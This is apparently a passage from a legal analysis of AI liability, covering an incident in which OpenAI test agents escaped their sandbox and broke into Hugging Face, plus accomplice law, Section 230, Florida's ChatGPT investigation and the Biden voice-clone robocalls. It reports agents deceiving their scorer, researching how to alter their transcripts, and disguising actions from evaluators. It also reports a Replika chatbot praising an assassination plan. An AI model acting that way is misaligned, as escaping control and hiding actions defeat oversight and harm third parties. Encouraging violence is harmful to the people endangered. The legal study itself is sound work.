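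State officials relied mostly on consumer-protection law. Fifteen states jointly demanded information from OpenAI. They complained that the company had let an experimental model operate without adequate safeguards or oversight, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama issued a subpoena on 24 August. California opened a formal investigation the same month and issued its own subpoena in late September. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* that Hawley called it reckless to have continued testing after the behaviour came to light.

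Hugging Face worked with OpenAI to repair the damage and did not sue. On 29 September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime law, Penal Code section 502. LASST is asking for a court order to keep OpenAI and its agents out of other people's computers, but not for damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

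California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports his two main claims, which are that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by deceiving the public about its safeguards, and that its practices are a public nuisance. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta wants an order changing OpenAI's practices, the return of money that people lost because of them, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a judge counted each loss of control as one violation, each defendant would owe about $200,000. The penalties could be far higher if the judge counted every customer whom OpenAI allegedly misled.

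OpenAI replied that Bonta had singled it out over a problem that every major AI company has found. It said it had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with his office, which Bonta disputes.

Bonta can avoid the problem of the agents' state of mind because people at OpenAI wrote the company's safety promises and decided how to run its tests. He can argue about what those people did and should have foreseen. A prosecutor who charged OpenAI with hacking would have to prove much more.

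### Why a hacking charge probably fails

If a human tester had done what the agents did, the case would be easy. The basic federal offence requires intentional access to a computer without authorisation. The tester would have used stolen credentials, and his note during the attack that it was outside his assignment would be close to a confession.

The offence applies to "whoever" gains access, which includes people and companies but not software. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, OpenAI might count as having gained access because it was the user of its own agents. Even then, a prosecutor would also have to show that a human intended the access, and the evidence so far suggests that OpenAI's staff wanted their agents to stay in the sandbox.

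The staff did intend the agents to hack something. Criminal law sometimes transfers intent from one victim to another, so a man who shoots at his enemy and kills a bystander is still guilty of murder. That rule would not apply here, because OpenAI was entitled to attack its own practice targets and so its staff had no guilty intent to transfer.

The same gap appears in fraud. In an article on Mondaq, a legal commentary website, lawyers describe a hypothetical struggling hospital that uses an AI agent to bill the government. The hospital tells the agent to maximise receipts and obey the law. After some months, the agent starts entering false codes that make treatments look more expensive. Health care fraud carries up to ten years in prison, but only for someone who acts "knowingly and willfully", and no one at the hospital has done so. At worst, its managers negligently failed to check the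 bills.

The gap would close if a manager noticed the false codes and left the agent running, because he would then know about the fraud and could hardly blame the agent for the next month's bills. Much therefore depends on what OpenAI's employees knew in July and when. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's allegation that the company knew its agents were out of control. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored obvious signs of escape in the preceding weeks. But an employee who knew that agents sometimes left the sandbox did not necessarily know that they would attack another company. A prosecutor would have a much better case against someone who learned of the attack on 11 July and deliberately let it continue.

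### What California law adds

LASST's suit relies on a slightly broader law, Section 502, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone or something else to access it. The word "causes" makes it easier to connect OpenAI to its agents' acts, and knowledge can be easier to prove than intent. The section creates both crimes and a right to sue, so a court's reading of it in a civil case could later help a prosecutor.

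LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It stops a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). The rule probably helps LASST less than it seems to, because it removes one excuse but LASST must still prove under section 502 that OpenAI acted with knowledge. The rule also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and the agents broke into Hugging Face's computers, not LASST's. It applies only in civil cases, so a criminal defendant could still argue that nobody expected the AI to do what it did.

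### Causing a crime through an innocent agent

Criminal law has long dealt with people who get others to commit crimes unwittingly. If a man gives a nurse poison for a patient and tells her it is medicine, he is the murderer and she is what lawyers call an innocent agent. The federal version of this rule, section 2(b) of title 18 of the US Code, covers anyone who wilfully causes a crime, even if nobody else is guilty. It would also apply to the man who used Claude Code for extortion.

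This works well when a criminal uses an AI agent as the poisoner used the nurse. It fails in the Hugging Face case because "wilfully" requires the person who started the chain of events to be guilty, and the agents' human principals appear to have been innocent.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) examines the case where an AI agent hires people. An agent with access to a credit card can already recruit workers through online job platforms, and one platform, RentAHuman, exists for this purpose. In one advertisement on the platform, an agent offered to pay someone to bring its user a Pepsi at the door of a Barcelona club. A worker hired the same way could collect a parcel of stolen bank cards without knowing what was in it.

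Krook considers three situations. In the first, a user gives an agent a lawful goal and the agent commits a crime to reach it. In the second, the user is anonymous and nobody knows what he wanted. In the third, a user tells a team of agents to commit a crime and they hire people to carry out parts of it. The user in the third situation is clearly guilty because he intended the crime, however many agents or workers came between him and the victim. The anonymous user may be guilty too, but the police have to find him and prove what he asked for. Only the first situation leaves a gap in the law, because the user did not intend the crime, any worker involved did not know about it, and the agent is not a person.

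The philosopher Andreas Matthias described such cases in 2004 as a "responsibility gap", in which a machine's maker cannot predict or control it well enough to deserve blame for what it does. Krook would fill the gap partly with strict liability, which allows a conviction without proof of any guilty state of mind. Krook would apply it to users and workers where the risk is common knowledge, and to developers for some kinds of harm to the public, and would create separate offences for people who knowingly bypass an AI's safeguards.

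The part about workers is hard to defend. Couriers who collect a parcel for a few dollars usually know less about the job than anyone else involved, and punishing them without proof of fault would do little to deter the agent's user or its developer. It would be fairer to punish only workers who ignored obvious warning signs, and courts can already convict those who were wilfully blind.

Agents and chatbots can also encourage people to commit crimes they were already considering. Jaswant Singh Chail told a companion chatbot on the app Replika that he was an assassin and meant to kill the Queen. The chatbot called the plan "very wise" and told him he could do it. Police later arrested him on royal grounds, where he was carrying a crossbow. Krook argues that a human who said the same things would probably have been guilty as an accessory, since English law requires very little encouragement.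 The Court of Appeal has said that if a man tells a husband he is going to kill the husband's wife, replying "oh goody" is enough. Chail was still guilty of his own crime, so the chatbot's involvement meant, at most, that nobody was punished for encouraging him.

### Recklessness

Recklessness seems the most natural basis for the case against OpenAI. ABC News quotes Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, who compares the developer to a tiger's owner who leaves the cage unlocked. The owner does not want the tiger to hurt anyone but knows that it might.

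This argument mostly fails under federal hacking law. Recklessly causing damage is an offence, but only if the offender first gained access intentionally. A company that recklessly deploys its agents, without intending them to enter anyone's computer, does not meet that requirement.

A prosecutor might try to prove wilful blindness instead. Under *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case whose test criminal courts also use, the defendant must have taken deliberate steps to avoid learning the truth. The test might cover an engineer who saw signs of an escape and switched off the alerts so that he would not have to report it, but it would not cover one who missed or underestimated the signs.

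The gap is much smaller for crimes that do not require intent, the most important of which is manslaughter. In 2020 the Californian power company PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after its badly maintained equipment started a fire that destroyed the town of Paradise. The charges did not require anyone at PG&E to have intended the fire. If an agent disabled a hospital's network and patients died, a prosecutor could take the same approach to the company that ran it, asking how dangerous the agent was and what the company had done about it. Under present law, a company may therefore be easier to convict when its agent kills someone than when it only breaks into a server.

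### Can the company be guilty when no employee is?

Companies commit crimes through people. In the United States, the doctrine of respondeat superior makes a company liable for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work and for its benefit, so one junior employee's crime can be enough to convict the company. English law is narrower and generally requires a senior manager to have committed the crime while acting within their authority, although several offences have special rules.

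Both approaches require a guilty human. In *United States v. Philip Morris USA* (2009), a federal appeals court held that corporate intent "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees". A prosecutor therefore cannot prove intent to hack by combining one engineer's knowledge that the sandbox leaked with another's knowledge that the agents were looking for help outside it. Some courts have let prosecutors combine employees' knowledge, most famously in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). But that case concerned the bank's failure to report large cash transactions, and knowing several facts is different from intending a result.

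*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) summarises a proposal by Mihailis Diamantis, an American law professor, under which a company could be guilty even if no human was. If a company controls an AI and benefits from what it does, the law should treat the AI's conduct as the company's own, much as it treats an employee's. Courts would infer the guilty state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct. One attraction is that the rest of corporate criminal law could stay as it is. A company could no longer escape guilt by replacing a clerk who commits fraud with an agent that does the same.

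Slabe's two main objections are that the rule would ignore the quality of a company's safeguards, making a careful developer as guilty as a careless one, and that patterns of conduct may be difficult and expensive to prove. The first objection applies equally to human employees, since American companies can be guilty even when an employee disobeyed clear instructions. Prosecutors soften that rule by giving credit for good compliance programmes, and could do the same for AI. The second objection may be weaker in a case like this one, where hundreds of agents left a written record. However, an agent had disguised what it was doing in parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, so a court could not fully trust the record.

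A larger problem is that Diamantis's rule might not cover the Hugging Face case. The rule requires that a company control the agent and benefit from it, but OpenAI's agents were out of the company's control and were spoiling its own test. A prosecutor could answer that OpenAI had the power to stop the agents and that it benefits from testing in general. Courts have interpreted the benefit requirement broadly for human employees. Still, the rule fits the hospital case better, because the false bills made money for the company that ran the agent.

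### A crime of failing to prevent harm

Slabe, a research fellow at ERA Cambridge and a former policy adviser in Australia, proposes creating a new offence rather than a new way of attributing existing ones. He models it on section 199 of the UK's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Under that section, a large organisation is guilty if an employee or other associate commits fraud intending to benefit it, unless it proves it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. It only has to prove this on the balance of probabilities, the civil standard.

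In Slabe's version, a prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by the statute, whatever the system "knew" or "intended", and that the defendant company had developed and deployed the system. Running it internally would count as deployment. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. It would be liable for its own failure to take care, so the court would not need to decide whether a machine can have a guilty mind.

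American law has partial precedents. Company officers can be convicted of food and drug violations they did not personally commit, as the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) and confirmed three decades later in *United States v. Park* (1975). An officer could defend himself by showing that he had been powerless to prevent the violation. Congress has also made it a crime for a bank to wilfully fail to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering, and that offence was central to TD Bank's guilty plea in 2024.

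Neither precedent goes as far as Slabe's proposed offence. The officers' crimes were misdemeanours, and the banking offence still requires wilfulness. Section 199 is also narrower, because a British prosecutor must first prove that a human committed fraud. Slabe's offence requires no underlying crime, so only the definition of harm would separate criminal cases from ordinary software failures. If Congress set a high threshold for harm, the Hugging Face break-in might not qualify, since Slabe writes that the damage was contained, but a low threshold could put a developer on trial because a shopping agent emptied a few customers' accounts by mistake.

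Placing the burden of proof on the defendant might bring a constitutional challenge. Due process requires the state to prove every element of a crime, but the Supreme Court held in *Patterson v. New York* (1977) that a legislature may make defendants prove an excuse that is not part of the crime's definition. Slabe's defence is probably such an excuse. A company would argue that carelessness is really an element of the offence, and that calling its absence a "defence" only spares the prosecutor from proving it.

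Then a jury would have to decide what counts as reasonable. OpenAI could point out that Anthropic, Meta and Google had also failed to seal their tests, but that would not settle the matter, because an entire industry can be careless. In 1932 a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios, even though few of their competitors carried them. Until the first trials, the companies would know little about what the standard required unless somebody issued guidance. The British government published guidance on reasonable fraud procedures before section 199 took effect.

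The best objection to a criminal offence is that it would make companies more secretive. The public learned about these break-ins mainly because the companies disclosed them, and OpenAI let METR's investigators read more than a thousand transcripts. METR writes that it was conscious throughout of the danger of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in. A criminal offence would increase that danger, because a company's lawyers would see every transcript as possible evidence for the prosecution. Slabe reports that two lawyers concluded the new state AI laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident. The offence would therefore work much better alongside a duty to report, with a penalty for concealment heavy enough to make hiding an incident riskier than reporting it.

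Slabe expects few convictions and thinks the offence would work mainly by changing how companies behave. He rejects strict criminal liability because it would convict a company that had done everything right. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress at a Senate hearing on 30 September to consider strict liability, but only where an agent causes death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The Hugging Face break-in would not meet any of these conditions.

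### Deterring the agent itself

Even a perfect offence of failing to prevent harm would leave some acts unpunished, because an AI agent may cause harm even when its developer has taken every reasonable precaution. Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor concentrate on these cases in *'Hard AI Crime'* (2024). They give the example of a trading agent that manipulates a market despite its designer's best efforts. The conduct would be a crime if a human did it, but neither the designer nor the machine deserves punishment. They call this a hard AI crime, and conclude that the law should focus on deterring the machine rather than on finding someone to blame.

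Nerantzi and Sartor's idea comes from the economic theory of crime, in which offenders weigh the gain against the expected penalty. A machine built to maximise a score might do this more consistently than people do, so a designer could have the agent count the penalty for manipulation against its score, without any need for it to feel guilt or fear prison. If a manipulative trade would earn the agent 100 points and it expected a 50% chance of detection, any penalty above 200 points would make the trade lose points on average. They would keep this system separate from criminal law, so that courts would not have to pretend that the machine was a wrongdoer.

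However, the state cannot impose such a penalty directly. It would have to require developers to build the penalty into their agents, which looks more like regulation than punishment. This is also harder with today's agents than with a simple trading program, because developers train language models on examples and rewards and cannot simply write a penalty for each crime into them.

The Hugging Face agents show how a penalty can fail. They expected the scorer to disqualify cheats, a kind of punishment, and apparently thought detection was likely. Hundreds of them still worked on deceiving the scorer, researched how to alter their own transcripts and attacked another company for clues. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments so that other agents could learn from the results. An agent that accepts a penalty to help the group is hard to deter by penalising only that agent.

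This was one incident, and many of the agents had impossible tasks, so they could not have passed honestly. A fairer test would offer agents an honest way to succeed and vary the penalty for cheating. Still, the incident suggests that a penalty needs a detection method the agents cannot tamper with, and that it may have to apply to the whole group. Otherwise, a heavier penalty could give them more reason to hide what they do.

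## Can the company whose model was misused be punished?

Under current American law, a company can usually be punished for a user's crime only if someone at the company knew about the crime and meant to help. Unlike cases in which an AI agent breaks the law unprompted, these cases involve at least one clearly guilty human, the user. Florida's attorney general and several senators want to make it easier to punish developers, while the White House wants to stop states from punishing them for what their users do.

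### When helping becomes a crime

A developer whose customer uses its model to cheat a pensioner has not committed the fraud, so a prosecutor would have to prove that the developer was an accomplice. Under section 2(a) of title 18 of the US Code, anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, commands, induces or procures" a federal crime can be punished as if they had committed it. A judge can generally fine a company up to $500,000 for a felony, or twice the gain or loss if that is more.

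An accomplice must do something that helps the crime and must intend to help it. In 1938 Judge Learned Hand wrote that an accomplice must "seek by his action to make it succeed", and the Supreme Court later adopted that test. A voice-cloning company helps a fraudster who uses its software, but its intent is harder to prove. In two recent decisions, the Supreme Court explained why knowing that some customers are criminals isn't enough. Both were civil cases, but the Court relied on the criminal law of accomplices.

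*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub, in which an Islamic State gunman killed 39 people. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a law that allows suits against anyone who knowingly gives substantial help to such an attack. Islamic State had used the platforms for years to recruit and raise money. The relatives said the companies knew this and removed too little of the group's material.

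The Court unanimously rejected the claim because the relatives had not shown "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the attack. The companies had treated Islamic State much like any other user, and failing to remove it did not amount to taking part in the attack. The relatives also did not allege that the gunman had used the platforms to plan the attack.

In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Mexican government sued seven American gun companies over weapons that reached drug cartels. A 2005 statute protects gun makers from most suits over criminal misuse of their products, but not if they knowingly broke a gun law. Mexico therefore argued that the companies had aided dealers' illegal sales. It said they kept supplying dealers they knew were dishonest, and made pistols with names such as "El Jefe" to appeal to the cartels.

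Mexico also lost unanimously. It had not identified specific illegal sales that the companies helped bring about, and the Court saw their failure to police dealers as indifference at most. The Court also reasoned that the pistols might appeal to law-abiding customers too. It accepted that a company can be an accomplice to a whole category of crime, but only if its participation is "pervasive, systemic, and culpable".

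A developer that knows a few of its million users are fraudsters is in much the same position as the gun makers. However, *Taamneh* fits chatbots less well in one respect. Twitter carried Islamic State's messages and had no known link to the nightclub attack, whereas a chatbot may write the email that deceives a victim, which is help much closer to the crime. In that case, the developer's best defence is that none of its staff knew about the conversation.

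### What would change the answer

A company faces far more legal risk if it designs or sells its product for crime. Vincent Ramos ran Phantom Secure, a Canadian company that sold encrypted phones. Such phones are lawful, but he told undercover agents posing as drug traffickers that he had made his specifically for drug trafficking. He pleaded guilty to a racketeering conspiracy and was sentenced to nine years in prison in 2019. Someone who advertises a voice-cloning service on a fraud forum, with a script for fake calls asking for bail money, would face a similar risk.

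A supplier can also become guilty because of what it learns about one customer. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Supreme Court held that selling sugar and yeast to illegal distillers did not by itself make the sellers part of the distillers' conspiracy. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), it upheld the conviction of a mail-order drug company that sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than his patients could need. The company had encouraged bulk orders and continued to do so after the Bureau of Narcotics warned it that convicted doctors were using it as a source. Although *Direct Sales* was a conspiracy case, the Court used it in *Smith & Wesson* as an example of what an accomplice does.

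The comparison isn't perfect, because the law tightly restricted morphine, and a seller of a restricted drug has more reason to be suspicious than a seller of general-purpose software. A prosecutor would look for other signs that an AI company had joined in the crime, such as advice on avoiding detection or a special price for a customer it knew was a fraudster.

Some crimes require less proof of intent. Under section 2339B, a person who knowingly provides a service to a designated foreign terrorist organisation faces up to 20 years in prison, or life if someone dies. The prosecutor must show that the person knew about the organisation's designation or its terrorism, but not that he wanted an attack to succeed. A developer that discovered an Islamic State account and kept serving it would therefore be easier to convict than one that did the same for a fraudster.

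### Does Section 230 cover text that a model writes?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". It is the main reason people can't sue a social network over a user's defamatory post. The protection doesn't cover content that the service helped create or develop, and nobody knows exactly how that limit applies to a chatbot.

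A developer could argue that other people provided the information, since the user wrote the prompt and strangers wrote the training data. This argument is most convincing when a fraudster pastes in his own letter and asks the model to correct the spelling, and much weaker when he types one line and the model writes the whole letter. Many courts ask whether a service contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful, and a model that makes up the false claims seems to do so.

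Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* that Section 230 would not protect content generated by AI. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the section as members of Congress, have taken the same view. These opinions do not bind courts, and the Supreme Court has not decided the question.

Section 230 does not restrict federal criminal law, so the dispute does not affect federal prosecutors. It matters in private lawsuits and state prosecutions, because Section 230 overrides conflicting state laws. In 2016 a California judge relied on it to dismiss pimping charges against the executives of Backpage, a classified advertising site. OpenAI might try the same defence in Florida. Prosecutors there could answer that ChatGPT wrote its own replies, or that their complaint is about how OpenAI designed the product.

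### The Florida investigation

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026 over Phoenix Ikner's use of ChatGPT. Ikner is accused of killing two people in a shooting at Florida State University a year earlier. Perry (2026), in *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*, reports that Ikner had asked ChatGPT when the campus was busiest, how Florida punishes school shooters and how many victims it takes to attract media attention. Uthmeier later extended the investigation to the murder of two University of South Florida students, because the main suspect had also used ChatGPT.

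*Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes Uthmeier: "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder." It cites a Florida law under which anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime is as responsible as the person who commits it. But Florida's standard jury instruction also requires the helper to have consciously intended the crime to be done. A librarian who told Ikner when the campus was busiest would not be guilty of murder just for answering. The question about media attention should have alarmed the librarian, but a person can be alarmed without wanting the crime to happen, and failing to call the police is not usually a crime.

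The investigation therefore depends on what people at OpenAI knew. Uthmeier demanded the company's policies and training materials on users' threats and on cooperation with the police, as well as organisation charts and a list of employees who work on ChatGPT. He told reporters that his office would examine "who knew what", according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. *Taamneh* suggests that it isn't enough to show that staff knew some users were violent, though the ruling doesn't bind Florida courts on Florida criminal law. Evidence that an employee had read Ikner's conversations before the shooting would be much more serious, but the prosecutor would still have to prove an intent to help him.

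### The Florida proposal

On 8 September Uthmeier proposed a law that might avoid this problem. It would let prosecutors seek criminal penalties against a company that owns, controls or distributes an AI system that takes part in a crime. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* reports that it would cover companies with "practical control" over a system's design, training, deployment and safety settings. The penalties could include heavy fines, payments to victims, court-ordered monitoring and suspension of the company's business in Florida.

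The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) reports that Uthmeier's office did not specify what knowledge, intent or involvement prosecutors would have to prove under the proposed law. Uthmeier said that "the company that built it is not a bystander", which sounds as if a company could be guilty because of its product alone, but he also asked how aware executives were of the crimes and what they had intended.

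If the law requires knowledge and intent, it will add little but new penalties to Florida's existing accomplice law. If it requires neither, it will be a form of strict liability, and a developer could be guilty because its chatbot gave a stranger an answer that seemed harmless. Lawmakers could compromise by requiring recklessness. A company would then be guilty if it knew its chatbot was likely to help people plan shootings and released it anyway without good reason. Uthmeier had no draft when he announced the plan. Fox 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* reports that he intends to seek the law in the regular session that begins in March, unless the governor calls a special session first.

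### Senator Blackburn's draft

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act on 18 March 2026. Most of its liability provisions are civil. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains that developers would have to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, and that people could sue them for negligence, breach of warranty or strict liability, none of which requires intent. The draft would also repeal Section 230 two years after becoming law. Advanced developers that refused to take part in federal safety evaluations could face fines of at least $1 million a day.

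The draft's criminal provisions are much narrower. They cover chatbots that solicit minors for sexually explicit conduct or encourage self-harm, and carry fines of up to $100,000 per offence. Blackburn took them from Senator Josh Hawley's GUARD Act, which also covers chatbots that promote violence. As introduced, Hawley's bill makes it a crime to design, develop or offer a chatbot "knowing or with reckless disregard for the fact" that it poses a risk of soliciting minors. Recklessness is considerably easier to prove than an accomplice's intent.

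Reason Foundation's *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights* objects that the bill would punish design choices that create a risk of harm, even if no harm follows. That is a fair criticism of the original wording, since almost any general-purpose chatbot poses some risk. An amended text from the Senate Judiciary Committee partly addresses this by covering chatbots that engage minors in sexual conduct, rather than those that might. It also raises the maximum fine to $250,000 per offence. The committee approved the GUARD Act unanimously on 30 April, but the bill will lapse with the current Congress if it has not passed both houses by early January 2027.

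Neither set of criminal provisions covers a developer whose model helps someone commit fraud or hack into a bank. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a separate bill that would make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

### The White House clause

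The Trump administration wants to limit state penalties instead. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that Congress not let states "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". States could still enforce general laws against developers, including those on fraud and consumer protection.

These two recommendations are hard to reconcile. Florida's accomplice law is general, but using it against OpenAI would penalise a developer in connection with a user's crime. *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (Tran, 2026) identifies a grey area between a developer's duty to design its product safely and its liability for other people's acts. OpenAI would presumably object that Uthmeier wants to punish it for a shooting committed by someone else, while he would say that he is targeting the company's own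 part in the crime.

Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, compare the clause to Section 230 and to the statute that protects gun makers. The gun statute has an exception for companies that knowingly aid illegal sales, so Mexico could at least try to prove that the gun companies had done so. The White House clause is broader because it states no exception for a developer that knowingly helps a criminal. Congress could easily add one, and the framework changes no law until Congress acts.

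The clause would not limit federal prosecutors, so it doesn't directly contradict Trump's later claim that the government has "tremendous" criminal power over AI companies. It would leave that power mostly to the federal government, which means far fewer prosecutors could bring a case against a developer.

### The argument from proportion

*A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, makes the fullest case for limiting developers' liability. It argues that founders who face crippling fines or prison for other people's misuse of a general-purpose tool will be less likely to build one. The firm invests in AI companies and would lose money if courts imposed such penalties. It acknowledges an interest but presents it as a reason to trust the firm, saying that its funds last 10 to 20 years, so it wants a market that the public will accept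 for that long.

The firm concedes that a developer can change a model's design and a user can't, but argues that a developer afraid of liability will block too much. Suppose fraudsters use a voice-cloning service to steal $5 million a year. The company could stop them by refusing to clone any voice except the customer's own, but this would cost it $1 million in fees and honest customers, such as film-makers, $20 million in lost benefits. If the company had to pay for every fraud, it would impose the ban because it would save $5 million and lose only $1 million, even though society would lose $21 million to prevent $5 million of theft.

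Comparing costs and benefits can also support liability. If a simple check on new accounts cost $500,000, prevented $3 million of fraud and barely troubled honest customers, the company should install it. But a company that never pays for the losses from fraud has no direct financial reason to install it. The a16z proposal mostly relies on punishing the fraudsters, but many of them are abroad or have no assets that a court could collect.

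a16z would have courts presume that the user is liable for what he prompts a model to produce. A victim could overcome the presumption if responsibility clearly lay with the developer, for instance because it had designed the product for wrongdoing. The firm also wants caps on damages, and protection for developers that look for misuse or promptly report failures. The last idea deserves support even from people who reject the rest, because a law that punishes only companies with knowledge gives them a reason not to look.

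### Two companies and one fraudster

Suppose a man opens an account with a voice-cloning company, clones a teenager's voice and uses it to cheat the boy's grandmother out of $5,000. The company has received no complaints about him and has no other reason to suspect him. Now suppose he has been running the same fraud through a second company for three months. A bank, a police force and four victims have written to that company naming his account. An employee confirms the fraud and tells a manager, who keeps the account open because the man pays well.

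| Rule | Company with no warning | Company that confirmed the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Federal accomplice law | Not guilty | Probably guilty |
| Florida proposal | Possibly guilty, depending on the state of mind required | Very probably guilty |
| Blackburn's draft | No new crime; liable in a civil suit if the product was defective | No new crime; a much stronger civil suit |
| White House clause | No state penalty | Perhaps no state penalty |
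| a16z's presumption | User liable | User liable unless the company was clearly responsible |

The second company would argue that, like Twitter, it merely failed to close an account. But its software makes a new recording each time the man orders one, and the manager knows what the next recording is for. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that someone who actively takes part in a crime with full knowledge of it has the intent required of an accomplice. Under respondeat superior, a court would attribute the manager's guilt to the company.

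The case depends on whether somebody understood the warnings. If the letters went unread, the company was careless, but carelessness doesn't make it an accomplice. If the manager suspected the truth and told his staff not to investigate, a prosecutor could argue wilful blindness. A company that receives thousands of complaints a day, many of them false, could plausibly say it missed six.

Existing accomplice law distinguishes between these two companies better than either Florida's outline or the White House clause does. Florida's outline specifies no required state of mind, so it could make both guilty. The White House clause, read literally, could protect both from state penalties. The remaining weakness of accomplice law is that a company faces no criminal penalty if it neglects its inbox and so fails to prevent a fraud it could have stopped with little effort. A failure-to-prevent offence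 would cover that company, and so might a civil suit for negligence.

### Open-weight models

If the man downloads an open-weight model and runs it on his own computer, he has no account that anyone could report to the developer or that the developer could close. The developer's last contribution to the fraud was probably releasing the model months earlier, when it knew only that some strangers would misuse it. Under *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson*, that is almost certainly not enough to make the developer an accomplice.

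The developer could still be guilty if it had built the model for fraudsters and offered it to them. More often, someone else will have adapted the model, and that person may be the better target. A programmer who trains an ordinary open-weight model to write scam letters and sells the result to known fraudsters has helped them and intended to. A website that hosts his version can receive a specific warning and remove the model, so its position is closer to the voice-cloning company's.

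Under Blackburn's draft, a deployer (a company that offers a model to users) would carry a developer's civil liability if it substantially modified the model. This makes sense for a large business but is of little use when the person who modified the model is anonymous and has no money. Florida's proposal might cover the original developer because the developer controlled the model's design and training, although anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards. It might also cover the website that hosts and distributes the model.

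a16z warns that liability for users' crimes would discourage open releases, because a developer can limit its risk only by limiting what users do. Open-weight models let small companies and researchers work without paying or depending on a large developer, so that would be a real loss. But the present law also gives an advantage to a developer that gives up control. A company that monitors its users may learn of a crime and become guilty if it goes on helping, while one that publishes its model will rarely learn enough about any user to face that risk.

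## What do civil penalties and lawsuits add to criminal law?

Civil law covers some conduct that a prosecutor would struggle to punish, including carelessness by companies and some impersonation that takes no money. It also works against unidentified offenders, because a judge can order the seizure of a website without knowing who runs it. It is much less effective at making individual offenders pay.

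### The Biden robocalls

On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of Democrats in the state got a call from what sounded like President Joe Biden, telling them to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had written the script and paid a New Orleans magician $150 to make the recording with voice-cloning software. The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, describes how Kramer then had a calling firm send out 9,581 calls that evening. The calls displayed the number of a local Democrat who was running a campaign for Biden and knew nothing about them. Confused voters called that person back throughout dinner.

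Four legal actions followed.

| Action | Against | Grounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC settlement, August 2024 | Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls | Rules on verifying caller ID | $1 million |
| FCC fine, September 2024 | Kramer | False caller ID | $6 million, which he refuses to pay |
| State prosecution, June 2025 | Kramer | Voter suppression, impersonating a candidate | Acquittal |
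| Suit by voters, November 2025 | Kramer and three companies | Voting rights, robocall and state election laws | $22,500, which he refuses to pay, and a ban on repeating the conduct; the companies settled |

The FCC fined Kramer for displaying a misleading caller ID number, not for cloning Biden's voice. The Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 forbids this when the caller intends to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. Wire fraud would have been a poor fit because Kramer was not after the voters' money. Under the 2009 Act, intent to cause harm is enough, so the FCC did not have to show that any voter stayed home.

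The FCC started from its usual $1,000 per call and doubled it because the conduct was deliberate and harmful. It then multiplied the $2,000 by the 3,000 calls its staff had checked. If it had counted all 9,581 calls at the legal maximum of $14,067 each, the fine would have been almost $135 million. The FCC has reasoned in earlier cases that a larger amount per call would probably not deter people any better.

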